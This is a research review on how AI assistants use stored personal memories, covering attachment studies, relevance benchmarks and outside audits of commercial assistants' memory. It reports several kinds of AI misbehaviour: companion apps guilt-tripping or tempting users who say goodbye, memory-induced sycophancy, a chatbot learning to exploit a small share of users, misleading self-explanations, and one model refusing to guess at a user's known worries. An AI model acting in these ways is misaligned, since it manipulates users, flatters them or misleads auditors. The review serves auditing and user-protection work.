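A remark such as "I hope the trip is a good distraction after a hard month" contains both a stored fact and a kind tone. These results suggest that if the remark made our traveller feel closer to the assistant, its tone might be the main reason. A test would need to compare the remark with an equally warm one that used no stored fact to show that the memory contributed.

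### Open references to past conversations

Cox, Lee and Ooi (2023), in *Comparing How a Chatbot References User Utterances from Previous Chatting Sessions*, come closest to testing the effect of bringing up stored facts. They had 169 people, recruited through university noticeboards, talk to a chatbot about dental flossing once a week for three weeks. One version of the chatbot quoted what the person had said the week before ("Last week you said..."), another paraphrased it, and a third referred to the earlier discussion only in general terms.

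People found both versions of the chatbot that brought up users' own words more intelligent and more engaged in the discussion. Quoting users also made them more concerned that the chatbot was collecting too much personal information, although average ratings on every privacy question were on the unconcerned side of the scale. But the three groups did not differ significantly in whether they would want to continue using the chatbot.

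That is mild evidence against the idea that surfacing stored facts brings people back. Wanting to continue isn't the same as continuing, and these conversations were scripted, lasted a few minutes and were about dental care. The chatbot also brought up only facts relevant to the topic, such as last week's flossing, so the result tells us little about surfacing unrelated personal facts like the user's dog or break-up.

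Other work shows effects short of attachment. *M2HRI* (2026), in a small comparison of robots with and without memory, reports very large effects on how well people thought the robots recalled information and knew their preferences, and a smaller effect on how natural the interaction felt. It did not measure attachment. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (Quan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Jo and colleagues on CareCall, a chatbot for public-health check-ins, where long-term memory supported familiarity and greater disclosure about health. People may tell a familiar service more about their health without becoming attached to it.

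### What a null average can hide

An average near zero is consistent with memory affecting nobody or affecting a few people strongly. If one user in twenty felt two points closer because of memory and the rest felt no different, the average would rise by only 0.1, well inside the confidence interval from Akbulut and colleagues' trial. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, a chatbot learned to exploit the 2% of users who rewarded it, which is a reason to take such small groups seriously.

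Participants in Akbulut and colleagues' study varied widely in how their feelings of closeness changed over the week. Their model estimates that growth in closeness had a standard deviation of about 0.35 points per session across participants, more than twice the average growth. If the individual trends follow a bell curve, roughly a third of participants felt less close as the week went on. This variation means the average describes many individuals badly. It doesn't show that memory affects people differently, because it includes the control group.

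The effects of different facts could also cancel out. The traveller might be pleased when the assistant asks after Milo but hurt when it mentions the break-up, and a trial that switches the whole memory on or off would measure only the combined effect. Kirk and colleagues' estimate for memory has a similar limit, since it averages over warm and cold chatbots and over emotional and political conversations.

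Stronger effects seem plausible in some groups, including teenagers who use companion apps. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions. The posts describe comfort and a place to rehearse relationships, but also emotional dependence and disruption to school and social life. People could feel guilt, grief or obligation towards the companion even when they knew it was artificial. The researchers argue that memory contributes by giving the relationship a "shared past". They also cite earlier research in which forgotten details and model changes could feel like disruptions to a relationship rather than technical faults.

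These posts can't show how common such attachment is, or whether memory causes it. The team searched for posts that mentioned things like attachment together with distress, so it was bound to find them. It also inferred from the text that the writers were probably teenagers, and companion apps differ in many ways from an assistant that writes packing lists. But the posts suggest an effect that the trials were not set up to detect. Both trials compared people who had memory with people who never did, and neither took it away from someone who had relied on it for a year.

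### Pressure at the moment of goodbye

Research on farewells provides the clearest experimental evidence that a chatbot's wording can keep people talking. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, rising to more than half of the longest conversations. An app can therefore often detect that a user is about to leave.

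The team then audited six of the most downloaded companion apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai. GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with the companion before saying goodbye, and the researchers recorded the reply. Across 1,200 farewells, the apps used one of six manipulative tactics 37% of the time. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving ("You're leaving already?"). Some tempted the user to stay with something they would otherwise miss, such as a selfie the companion claimed to have taken. In others, the companion described itself as physically holding the user back.

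The researchers tested these tactics in experiments with 3,300 US adults. Participants chatted with a simulated companion that answered their goodbye with or without manipulation, and the researchers measured how long they stayed and how much they wrote afterwards. Manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times, but from a low baseline, since people who have just said goodbye normally do very little more. Participants stayed out of curiosity and anger at the attempt to keep them there, rather than enjoyment.

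The last experiment examined how these tactics could hurt the company. The tactics that extended the conversation also made people feel more manipulated, more inclined to stop using the app and more likely to speak badly of it. Needy or coercive wording had the worst effects. A company that judged this wording by session length would keep it, but might well drop it if it looked at return visits over the following months instead.

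These experiments show that wording at a farewell can prolong use. They don't show whether memory does, because De Freitas and colleagues did not compare farewells with and without remembered details, and none of the replies quoted above depends on a stored fact. A companion could use one ("Before you go, how is Milo?"), so the farewell is a useful condition to include in a test.

### Returning without attachment

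People also return to things they feel no bond with. Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Four weeks after the study ended, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey. In the word-game group, 62% said they had kept playing, while 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting. The study did not vary memory, and people who seek out a companion may behave differently from people assigned one. Still, if continued use were a sign of attachment, these results would suggest that people grew more attached to word games than to a companion chatbot.

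Memory can also bring people back to an assistant by saving them effort. If a company turned memory on for half its users and more of them returned than in the other half, the return rate alone would not show whether they had found the assistant more useful or had missed talking to it.

People don't always use an assistant more often when they find it more useful, either. Quan and colleagues gave 19 people an emotional-support companion with memory for 14 days. Participants rated its guidance as more helpful over time, but how often they used it showed no reliable trend. The study had no comparison version without memory, and it asked participants to use the companion daily, which left little room for frequency to change.

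*Before Bringing It Up* cautions against treating attachment or engagement as sufficient measures of a system's value. An audit should therefore measure separately whether users return, how useful they find the assistant, and how attached they become. Attachment can increase without added usefulness. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, warm chatbots left people sadder when the conversations ended and keener on AI companionship in future, but people did not rate them as more helpful than cold ones. If memory brought people back by being useful, we would expect higher helpfulness ratings and little change in how sad people felt when conversations ended.

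Closeness and perceived usefulness will often rise together, as they did in every group of Akbulut and colleagues' study. When they do, the ratings alone can't explain why people return, and an auditor also has to check whether the facts the assistant mentioned were relevant to the request.

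## Deciding which facts a reply needed

Before auditors can call a mention unnecessary, they need a relevance baseline, a standard for which stored facts a given reply needed. They should set it before they see any replies, because a graceful mention can seem justified once someone has read it. For example, a person who has read "I hope the trip is a good distraction after a hard month" may well find reasons for a packing list to refer to the break-up, while someone who sees only the request and the four stored facts probably won't.

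Researchers have built such standards to test how models handle memories the researchers supplied. The academic studies below did not apply them to a deployed assistant's memory, so that use remains a proposal.

### Precision and recall for a packing list

Two measures from research on search engines turn a baseline into a score:

precision = needed facts mentioned ÷ all stored facts mentioned

recall = needed facts mentioned ÷ all facts needed

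Suppose the baseline for our traveller's packing list includes the hand luggage and the knee injury, but not the break-up or Milo. The assistant writes a list for hand luggage, writes that it hopes the trip will be a distraction after the break-up, and asks who is looking after Milo. It mentioned three stored facts, and the list needed only one of them, so precision is 1/3. It mentioned one of the two needed facts, so recall is 1/2.

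Recall calculated this way misses facts that the assistant uses without mentioning them. If the assistant had added a knee support to the list without saying why, the reply would have used both facts in the baseline, but recall would still be 1/2. It makes more sense to calculate precision from the facts the reply mentions and recall from all the facts it uses, mentioned or not, which would give a recall of 2/2. Auditors can detect silent use by comparing replies generated with and without the fact.

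Some requests, such as one for a soup recipe, need none of the four stored facts. Recall is then 0/0, and so is precision if the assistant doesn't mention any of them. Auditors should therefore add up the counts over many requests before dividing. They should also report the number of unneeded mentions per hundred replies, which always has a value.

### Similarity between the fact and the request

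The easiest baseline counts a fact as needed if its text is similar enough to the request. Retrieval systems already calculate this similarity, which is convenient, but an auditor who uses it grades the system largely by the system's own measure.

Similarity is also a poor guide to need. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) includes 100 "baiting" questions that resemble something in the user's memory without being about it. In one, a user who plays basketball asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover. The user's sporting history matches the question well, but the question is about the friend. For one memory system, MemU, the average similarity between baiting questions and the memories it retrieved was around 80%, so a similarity baseline would classify most of those memories as needed.

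A stricter similarity threshold keeps out irrelevant memories but also excludes helpful ones. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the minimum similarity for including a memory from 0% to 60%. Failures in which a memory affected a reply on an unrelated topic fell from 50% to zero, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%.

### Labels from people

People can label each fact instead, if they have a clear test to apply. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) includes such a test in a prompt that asks a language model to check retrieved facts. A fact is necessary if omitting it would make the response worse, for instance by making it wrong, generic or inconsistent with a constraint the user has set. A fact that is merely on the same topic does not count as necessary.

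Auditors would need to tighten this test in two places. First, it also counts a fact as necessary if the user would reasonably expect the personalization, and some users might expect an assistant that knows about Milo to ask after him. Second, the model is instructed to keep borderline facts, which suits a filter but would make an audit lenient. One solution is to label such facts "optional" and calculate precision twice, once counting them as needed and once not.

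People agree closely on whether a reply needs a stored fact when the circumstances make the answer clear. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) pairs situations in which a preference should guide the answer with situations in which it should not. For example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee has enough credit for it in one situation, but only enough for the self-serve urn in the other. Two annotators who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed 99% of the time on whether the preference applied.

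Agreement is lower when people rate how badly a memory has distorted a reply. Pulipaka and colleagues' raters had an average weighted kappa of 0.59 for intrusions and 0.56 for sycophancy, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Labellers could easily disagree about the knee injury too, because only the traveller knows whether it still needs a brace.

### Whether the fact improves the answer

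Users can judge whether memory improved an answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. The same model wrote both replies, one with nine entries from the person's memory profile and one with none. After quality checks, 821 judgments remained.

When the model had ordinary instructions to use memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memory in 38.7% of comparisons and the reply without it in 41.9%, and the rest were ties. When the instructions encouraged the model to personalize whenever it could, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had picked pairs in which memory changed the reply substantially, so these results don't describe every request, but they show that a model can make a reply much more personal without making it better.

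Preferences are also noisy. Ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later and chose the same side only 68% of the time. People tended to prefer longer replies with more headings, and these traits predicted their choices better than any feature of memory use did. Because each reply drew on up to nine entries, a preference for it doesn't show which fact helped.

A more serious problem for this kind of audit is that users may prefer a reply that asks after Milo because it is friendly. If auditors use that preference to decide which facts the reply needed, any fact that pleases users will count as needed, even if it only adds warmth. Auditors should therefore ask only whether the reply would lead the traveller to pack the right things.

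### Whether the user allowed it

Users don't necessarily want to hear about a stored fact, since they had asked the assistant to remember few of the entries that Dash and colleagues examined. In *HUSH-Bench*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore separate a sensitive fact's relevance from its "warrant", meaning a reason in the current message to use it. In one of their cases, a user wants a low-key Saturday plan to "feel like myself again". The user's history includes painting, cycling, a gender transition and an LGBTQ support group. Suggesting a bike ride uses this history well, but suggesting that the user reconnect with the support group reopens a subject the user hadn't raised in that message.

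Xu and colleagues also tested what happens when the user explicitly invites the assistant to use earlier conversations. Across four models, use of the sensitive fact rose by 27 to 41 points on a 100-point scale, but the replies also went further beyond what the user had asked for.

A user's permission to mention a fact doesn't mean a reply needs it. Someone who is happy to talk about Milo still doesn't need him mentioned in a packing list. Permission works better as a separate label, so that mentioning a forbidden fact counts as a failure however useful the fact is.

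The choice of baseline changes the score a lot. Here is the same packing-list reply, which mentions the luggage, the break-up and Milo, under five baselines. The similarities are the invented ones from the earlier retrieval formula, and the other judgments are also invented.

| Baseline | Facts that count | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.35 | Luggage, knee, break-up | 2/3 | 2/3 |
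| Human labels, strict | Luggage, knee | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Human labels, optional facts included | Luggage, knee, Milo | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Improves the list | Luggage | 1/3 | 1/1 |
| Permission, with the break-up forbidden | Luggage, knee, Milo | 2/3 | Not applicable |

Similarity and permission give the same precision, but the break-up passes only on similarity and Milo passes only on permission, so auditors should publish the label for each fact as well as the totals. Human labels based on the task seem the best main standard, with measured improvement used to check a sample of them.

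### What the benchmarks found

OP-Bench contains 1,700 test items built around 20 users from a collection of long conversations. It covers three kinds of failure: irrelevance (418 items), sycophancy (400) and repetition (882). An irrelevant reply brings in personal information the question doesn't call for, such as a user's love of cooking in an explanation of web protocols. A repetitive assistant gives much the same reply to different questions.

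Hu and colleagues ran six language models without memory and with each of four memory systems. Overall scores were 26.2% to 61.1% lower with memory. On questions unrelated to anything in the user's history, GPT-4o-mini scored 99.9 out of 100 without memory, 77.6 with simple retrieval and 38.0 with MemU. Part of the cause was that the memory systems retrieved irrelevant facts. Requiring a minimum match score would reduce this, though not for baiting questions.

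A model without memories cannot misuse them, so its score on irrelevance is the best a system with memory could get. But it could suggest steak to a vegetarian because it has no record of their diet. Hu and colleagues measured the benefits of memory with a separate recall test. With GPT-4o-mini, the memory system MemOS answered 78% of the recall questions correctly, against 49% for simple retrieval, but it scored lower on OP-Bench (41.9 against 56.0). Annotators kept a question in OP-Bench only if they judged the reply with memory inappropriate compared with the reply without it, so failures are more common in the benchmark than in ordinary use.

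A baseline that covers only one reply at a time will miss repetition. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) includes a test of whether an assistant stops bringing up a preference it has already used several times. For example, a user might appreciate being asked who is looking after Milo before one trip but find the question tiresome by the fifth.

PersistBench measures two kinds of memory misuse. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of life inappropriately influences an answer about another. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait makes the model agree with the user when it should be objective. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% on the 200 leakage items and 97% on the 200 sycophancy items.

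Pulipaka and colleagues searched for items that cause these failures, so the rates do not estimate how often the failures happen in everyday use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote sets of memories and questions, three other models answered, and a judge model scored how badly they failed. A search algorithm then produced variations on the items that caused the worst failures. The researchers tested the results on further models to keep the items difficult, and people removed any that seemed unnatural. When the researchers paired a sample of the leakage questions with memories from other items, failure rates fell to between 2% and 20%, so much of the difficulty came from the original pairings.

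The scoring was also strict, because a model failed an item if any of its three replies failed. With one reply per item, the published median failure rates are 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy.

The benchmark's other 100 items can't be answered well without a stored memory, so a model can't do well by ignoring everything it knows. GPT-4o had a low leakage rate of 13%, but it failed 53% of these items. Gemini 3 Pro failed only 4% of them but 59.5% of the leakage items. Claude Opus 4.5 did fairly well on both sets, failing 2% and 18% respectively, so a model doesn't have to neglect useful facts to leave out irrelevant ones.

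Newer models still have trouble with this. Lu and colleagues tested eight, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and excluded replies that hedged between two answers. In 71% to 92% of the remaining pairs, the models used the preference in both situations, although it suited only one.

### Checks before mentioning a fact

*Before Bringing It Up* offers a more detailed way to label facts, based on interviews with 14 users of AI companions and virtual characters. Eight of them described occasions when a companion had remembered, forgotten or raised something unprompted. One was happily singing karaoke when the companion asked "are you okay?", two days after a low mood. Another wanted an iced drink and got a reminder to avoid cold things. But users also liked being remembered, as when a companion asked whether a batch of jasmine had dried yet, and one was annoyed at having to supply the same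 material twice. The interviews provide distinctions to test, but they can't establish what most users want, because the sample was small and consisted mostly of committed users of role-play and companion apps.

The researchers turned the interviews into Reconsider, a prompt that has a model put each stored fact through five checks, in order:

1. Validity: is the fact about the right person, and is it still true?
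2. Boundary and permission: has the user ruled out this use, or asked the assistant to check first?
3. Marginal value: would the reply be worse without it?
4. Present justification: is there a reason to use it now?
5. Scope: does the fact support the conclusion the model wants to draw from it?

Doing well on one check doesn't make up for failing another. The model then either ignores each fact, uses it to shape the reply without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks the user first. The question itself must not reveal the fact, which rules out "May I bring up your break-up?"

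For the packing list, the fact about luggage passes all five checks, and the model could either mention it or leave out large bottles without mentioning it. The knee injury passes if it hasn't healed, and the model could add a knee support to the list without comment. The break-up and Milo fail the marginal value check, so the model should ignore both. Auditors could use the four ways of handling a fact as labels, so that they can mark a fact as useful for the list but not worth mentioning.

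To test Reconsider, the researchers wrote 80 scenarios and had five models answer each one with the full prompt and with a short set of basic rules. In one scenario, a user who had been anxious about an exam wanted to celebrate after it went well. Under the short rules, DeepSeek suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the worries about "possibly failing", which brought them up again. With Reconsider, it mentioned only some recent tension and moved on to the evening.

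The checks can also make a model too cautious. When a user was losing sleep over "that thing", Grok with Reconsider replied that it couldn't tell what the user meant. With the short rules, it suggested the two known worries, a delayed project and a lease renewal, and both judges preferred that reply.

### Language models as judges

Those judges were two language models, GPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. Both favoured Reconsider overall, by net margins of 15 and 23 percentage points, but they gave the same verdict on only 220 of the 400 pairs, counting "cannot distinguish" as a verdict (kappa = 0.34).

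When both judges picked a winner, they disagreed on 51% of the pairs that GPT had written and 28% of the others. In a separate rating task, each judge also gave relatively higher ratings to models from its own company. This could be favouritism or a difference in standards, and two judges are too few to tell which. An audit of ChatGPT should not rely on an OpenAI model alone to decide which mentions were appropriate.

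A judge model may also be biased towards replies that use memory. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 chose the reply with memory in 67% of the comparisons where users had a strong preference, while the users chose it in 45%. Auditors who relied on such a judge to compare replies would underestimate how often memory made them worse.

Pulipaka and colleagues told their judge to look for inappropriate influence, and it erred in the other direction. In a check of 52 leakage replies, a human annotator found 20 failures. The judge flagged 17 of those, but it also flagged 8 of the 32 replies that the annotator considered acceptable. That is tolerable in a benchmark full of failures. But if the judge made errors at the same rates on 1,000 everyday replies, of which 50 were bad, it would correctly flag about 43 and wrongly flag about 238. Everyday replies may be easier to judge than these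 test items, but auditors can't assume so. They need human labels for a sample of the replies they are auditing, including replies that the judge passed.

### When the reply needs an emotional fact

Suppose our traveller writes, "I can't face packing for this trip. Everything feels pointless at the moment." The stored facts haven't changed, but the break-up may now matter most. A baseline that always treated emotional facts as irrelevant would mark a considerate reply that drew on the break-up as a failure.

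Fu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ENPMR-Bench*, tested models on 1,872 short emotional-support conversations in Chinese. With advice from experts, they used Maslow's hierarchy of needs to decide what kind of memory would help. For example, a lonely user should hear about a relationship, and someone with low self-esteem about a relationship or a past success. The four similarity search systems they tried ranked the intended memory first less than 10% of the time, and even the best put it in the top ten only 46% of the time. People who feel low often don't use words that match the memory that might comfort them.

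Using the intended memory seemed to improve the replies. When DeepSeek-V3 chose its own memory, GPT-4o gave its replies an average empathy score of 4.59. The score rose to 4.91 when the researchers supplied the intended memory. Human raters' scores also rose, from 4.23 to 4.63.

However, the benchmark required the model to recall a memory in every reply, so it can't show when bringing up nothing would have been kinder. It also counts only one memory as correct, the one the researchers used to generate the conversation, even when another seems like a good choice too. In one example, a photographer feels that nobody understands his environmental work. The intended memory is of a professor who appreciates it. Gemini instead recalled a little girl who, after seeing his exhibition, asked her mother whether they could use fewer plastic bags.

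For requests like these, labellers should list several facts a reply could use and decide whether a reply that uses none would be acceptable. Auditors should score these requests separately from practical ones, because comfort is part of the task and mentioning the break-up is much weaker evidence of an attempt to build attachment.

### OpenAI's criteria for good memory

OpenAI has published three criteria for good memory in ChatGPT, with a test for each. ChatGPT should carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. In these tests, it should recall a user's camera equipment when recommending accessories, suggest vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and stop recommending restaurants in Singapore after the user has gone home.

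None of these criteria, as OpenAI describes them, penalizes a mention because the reply didn't need it. The test for carrying context forward rewards the model for using relevant facts correctly, which is closer to recall than to precision. A packing list that accounted for the hand luggage would pass whether or not it also mentioned Milo. The other two criteria rule out some mentions. Mentioning Stan would fail because OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, and treating a finished trip as current would also fail. But a fact that is accurate, up to date and not forbidden can appear in any reply without affecting the score. OpenAI names relevance as an aim of its new memory system and may well test for unneeded mentions internally, but it hasn't published such a test.

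One of the company's own examples shows why auditors should judge the whole answer. A user asks for help planning a July work trip to Singapore with a few free days at the end. With memory, ChatGPT builds the plan around wildlife photography, quiet dinners and strong air conditioning, which suits this user better. Without memory, it gives a more generic itinerary but ends with packing advice: breathable work clothes, comfortable shoes, a small umbrella and a light layer for the air conditioning. The personalized answer has no packing advice, and a test that checked only whether ChatGPT had used the stored preferences would not detect the omission.

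## Finding out from outside which facts an assistant uses

After auditors decide which facts a packing list needed, they have to find out which ones the assistant used. Without the company's help, they can work only with what any user can get: the replies, the page that lists memories, the labels some products put under an answer, and exported data. None of these fully shows the retrieval step.

### Invented users with traceable facts

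In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) audited the memory of five commercial assistants from the outside. In June and July 2026 they ran about 3,800 conversations on ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Claude and Replika, using free accounts with invented histories. They were studying privacy, but most of their method also applies to studying attachment.

The researchers began with two invented people, each with 83 attributes, from blood type and credit score to divorce, favourite food and pets. When an assistant mentioned one of these values, they needed to be able to tell that it came from the account. An assistant might guess that a dog is called Milo, a common name, but it is very unlikely to guess "Tarquin Oats". So they had a language model invent rare but plausible values and unusual combinations, such as a young adult with a rare chronic illness, and used an older model,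 GPT-2, to check that the values were hard to predict. Security researchers call planted values like these canaries.

The accounts then had to acquire the facts, so a language model wrote conversations, typos included, in which the user mentions them while getting help with an ordinary task such as an email or a budget. Each person needed about 13 conversations of 10 to 14 turns, and the user never asked the assistant to remember anything. In another version, the user pasted in text that happened to contain phrases like "remember this", which raised the average share of attributes stored from 49% to 58%. A fact can therefore be stored because of wording the user never meant as an instruction.

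A program typed the messages into each product's website, and the researchers handled logins and CAPTCHAs by hand. They had to drop Grok because its bot detection blocked the program, and Meta AI and Perplexity because both removed long-term memory during the study.

To find out what each assistant had stored, the team read its memory page, if it had one, and asked, "What do you remember about me?" They then asked about each attribute by name. They also used indirect probes, including tasks that the assistant could complete only by using the attribute, sentences for it to finish, and scenarios with time pressure. GPT-4.1 compared the replies with the true values, and its labels matched human labels for 99% of a sample of 500.

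### What the assistants stored and what they showed

For the main comparison, the team deleted the chat histories so that only separately saved memories should remain. The table gives the share of the 83 attributes that each method found in accounts trained without memory cues.

| Assistant | Memory page | General question | Specific questions | All three combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 40% | 31% | 71% | 81% |
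| Gemini | 0% | 17% | 30% | 34% |
| Copilot | 0% | 18% | 35% | 40% |
| Claude | 25% | 6% | 25% | 31% |
| Replika | 39% | 42% | 48% | 59% |

On average, asking specific questions revealed 21 percentage points more than the memory page did, but the gap varied widely between assistants. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on a memory page, so everything the questions revealed counts towards their gap. Claude had no gap. An auditor who read only ChatGPT's memory page would have missed about half of what the team found.

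Asking once isn't enough either. ChatGPT disclosed 71% of the attributes at least once, but only 35% of its replies to specific questions contained the right value, so even a fact it could produce came out only about half the time. The form of the question also mattered. Copilot denied having a user's birth date when the team asked for it directly, then disclosed it when they probed indirectly.

The team also deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still gave the right value in 27% of its replies to specific questions. Claude's rate fell from 10% to under 1%, and Gemini's from 10% to zero. Copilot's rate only fell from 25% to 24%, but in the accounts trained with memory cues it fell from 33% to 2%. This gap within one product suggests that the result depends heavily on the account or the day, and two invented people are too few to average out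 that variation.

Some of the leakage could be lucky guessing, because attributes like relationship status have few possible values. A control account that had never received the facts would show how often this happens. But guessing is unlikely to explain why ChatGPT also disclosed the user's ulcerative colitis after that fact was deleted. A delay in deletion is a likelier explanation. OpenAI warns that deletions take time to propagate, and when a user turns off references to past chats, it schedules the information drawn from them for deletion within 30 days, so forty-eight hours may have been too short. Auditors who want to know how an assistant behaves without information about the break-up should use a new account that never received it, rather than delete it from an old one.

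### Requests that never ask for memories

An assistant might answer "Do you remember my relationship status?" correctly every time and never mention the user's break-up when writing a packing list. Asking about a fact makes the system much more likely to retrieve it, because the question matches the fact, and the model then needs the fact to answer. An auditor can learn from these answers what is stored, but not what the assistant brings up unprompted. FORGETMENOT uses tasks that are closer to ordinary use, but each one is designed to need a stored fact, which a good assistant should then mention.

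Jarin and colleagues flagged replies that disclosed a true fact other than the one in question. Their disclosure rates leave these replies out, but an audit of volunteered facts would count them.

An auditor could keep the invented people and the traceable values but replace the questions with everyday requests. Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* proposes a similar experiment, in which researchers set up controlled memory profiles, ask the same questions with each one and measure how the answers change. Both experiments are still proposals.

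For the packing list, the traveller might own a 31-litre Corrib rucksack, have a knee injury from a curling match, have recently separated from someone called Ilmar, and have a dog called Tarquin Oats. All four details should be about equally odd, since a model may be more likely to mention a strange name than a plain fact. The auditor then asks for packing lists, soup recipes and other everyday things, each in a new chat. They count how often each detail appears and compare the counts with the relevance baseline.

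Questions about memory should come last, because asking about Ilmar puts him into the chat history and makes him a recent topic. They are still worth asking, because they help explain why Ilmar never appears in a packing list. If the assistant can't name him when asked, it may never have stored him. If it can, the system had the fact and either didn't retrieve it for the packing lists or retrieved it and left it out.

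If the user allows it, ChatGPT's temporary chats can draw on existing memories without creating or updating any. An auditor could therefore ask for 200 packing lists without filling the account's history with them, but should compare a sample with ordinary chats in case temporary ones use memory differently.

The number of requests matters because unneeded mentions may be rare. If a fact appears in none of 100 replies, its true rate could be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence limit. An auditor needs roughly 430 replies for each fact to reliably distinguish one that appears in 5% of replies from one that appears in 10%. The replies should come from several accounts, since those from one account all depend on the same stored facts.

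Even a large count of mentions covers only the facts an assistant brings up, not those that influence its answers without being mentioned. Test accounts also can't show how a mention feels to a user. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that simulated audits without memory miss harms that develop as a system adapts to a person, and that a remark someone once welcomed may later seem harmful to them. Planting memories in test accounts partly answers this objection, but an account with 13 scripted conversations is a poor substitute for someone who has confided in an assistant for two years.

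### Labels under the reply

ChatGPT now gives users some information about which memories it used. In May, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced "memory sources" for all ChatGPT models. These appear as a Sources list below some replies. Users can open an item or mark it as not relevant, and they can correct or delete some kinds of items.

OpenAI acknowledges that the list is incomplete. *ChatGPT’s improved memory makes it feel way more personal*, from Tom's Guide, quotes a January release note saying that any past chat used to answer a question would appear as a source. But the May announcement warned that the list may include only some of the most relevant chats that ChatGPT "searched and referenced", and that it may not show every factor behind an answer. The current help page repeats the second warning.

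Traceable facts would let an auditor measure how much the Sources list omits. Any reply that names the dog, Tarquin Oats, must have used the stored fact about him, unless the user has just mentioned him. Suppose 80 replies name him, and Sources lists a chat or memory about him for only 60. The list then omits him a quarter of the time. It could omit facts more often when they influence a reply without being mentioned, and this test wouldn't detect that.

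If a past chat listed as a source mentions both the rucksack and the break-up, the listing doesn't show which of them ChatGPT used. OpenAI also leaves Sources out of shared links, so auditors have to capture the list from inside the account.

Gemini has similar labels. A "Previous chats" label appears below replies that referenced earlier chats, according to Google's *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a "Your saved info" label for facts the user asked Gemini to keep. Google warns that Gemini may display either label incorrectly, so an auditor can't treat a label as proof that Gemini used a memory. PPC Land reports that users of AI Mode, part of Google's search engine, can tap icons to see the personal data behind an answer.

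Claude shows its searches of past chats as tool calls with citations, but Anthropic describes no such citations for saved topics. If the assistant brought up Tarquin Oats from a topic file, the auditor would have to infer the source from the name. Claude marks chats in which the user has turned memory off, which helps an auditor document a comparison of chats with and without memory.

### The assistant's own explanation

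Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* says that Gemini "will try to reference or explain" the information it used from connected apps, and suggests that users ask for more if it doesn't. For past chats, 9to5Google (2026) gives the follow-up question "Did you use any info from past chats".

Researchers distinguish between a faithful explanation, which reflects what led to an output, and a plausible one, which only sounds reasonable. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) tests for faithfulness by inserting a word into the input. Suppose a model judges that Jordan, who stayed late to finish a colleague's report, was being generous. The researchers insert "secretly" and ask again. If the judgement changes, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. An auditor could similarly remove a stored fact, check whether the reply changes, and compare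 the result with what the assistant had said about the fact's influence.

Several findings are reasons to distrust such explanations. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) shows that different wording can shift a model's reports about its own state, such as "I'm uncertain", while the underlying state stays the same. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking for an explanation can influence the decision itself, and that sycophancy can lead a model to give a coherent but misleading reason. An auditor who asks "Did you mention my break-up to make me feel closer to you?" may simply get agreement. A model can also explain itself differently on different runs, so a single answer is even less useful.

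However, the largest assistants may be fairly good at naming a fact that influenced them. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models edited a text to show what would have changed their own prediction, and the researchers checked whether the edit did change it. Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of 12 percentage points in the success rate.

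But these models were explaining predictions about text in their context. When separate software ranks the stored facts, the model doesn't receive the scores or the facts the software rejected, so it has no information about why Tarquin Oats was in its context. Nor does its context normally show whether training rewarded warm remarks about pets. An assistant's explanation is worth recording as a lead for further testing, but it can't settle whether the aim was to help the user or to retain them.

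### Donated conversations

Auditors can also ask real users to donate their chat exports. Garimella extracted 12,112 saved memories from the exports of about 1,200 ChatGPT users, 766 of whom had at least one, and used GPT-5 to label them. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked ChatGPT to save them, compared with the 4% that Dash and colleagues found. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass, and the labels may contain errors.

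An unneeded mention of something emotional could matter a great deal to some of the donors. Among 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 classified 46 (8%) as dependent on ChatGPT for mental-health support. The figure is rough because GPT-5 worked from short notes, but a test account can't substitute for these users.

Exports also preserve the order of events. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) matches each saved memory to the user's message just before it and searches that message for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. The search allows for typos, but when the matching was too loose, it wrongly counted questions like "do you remember the news?" as commands.

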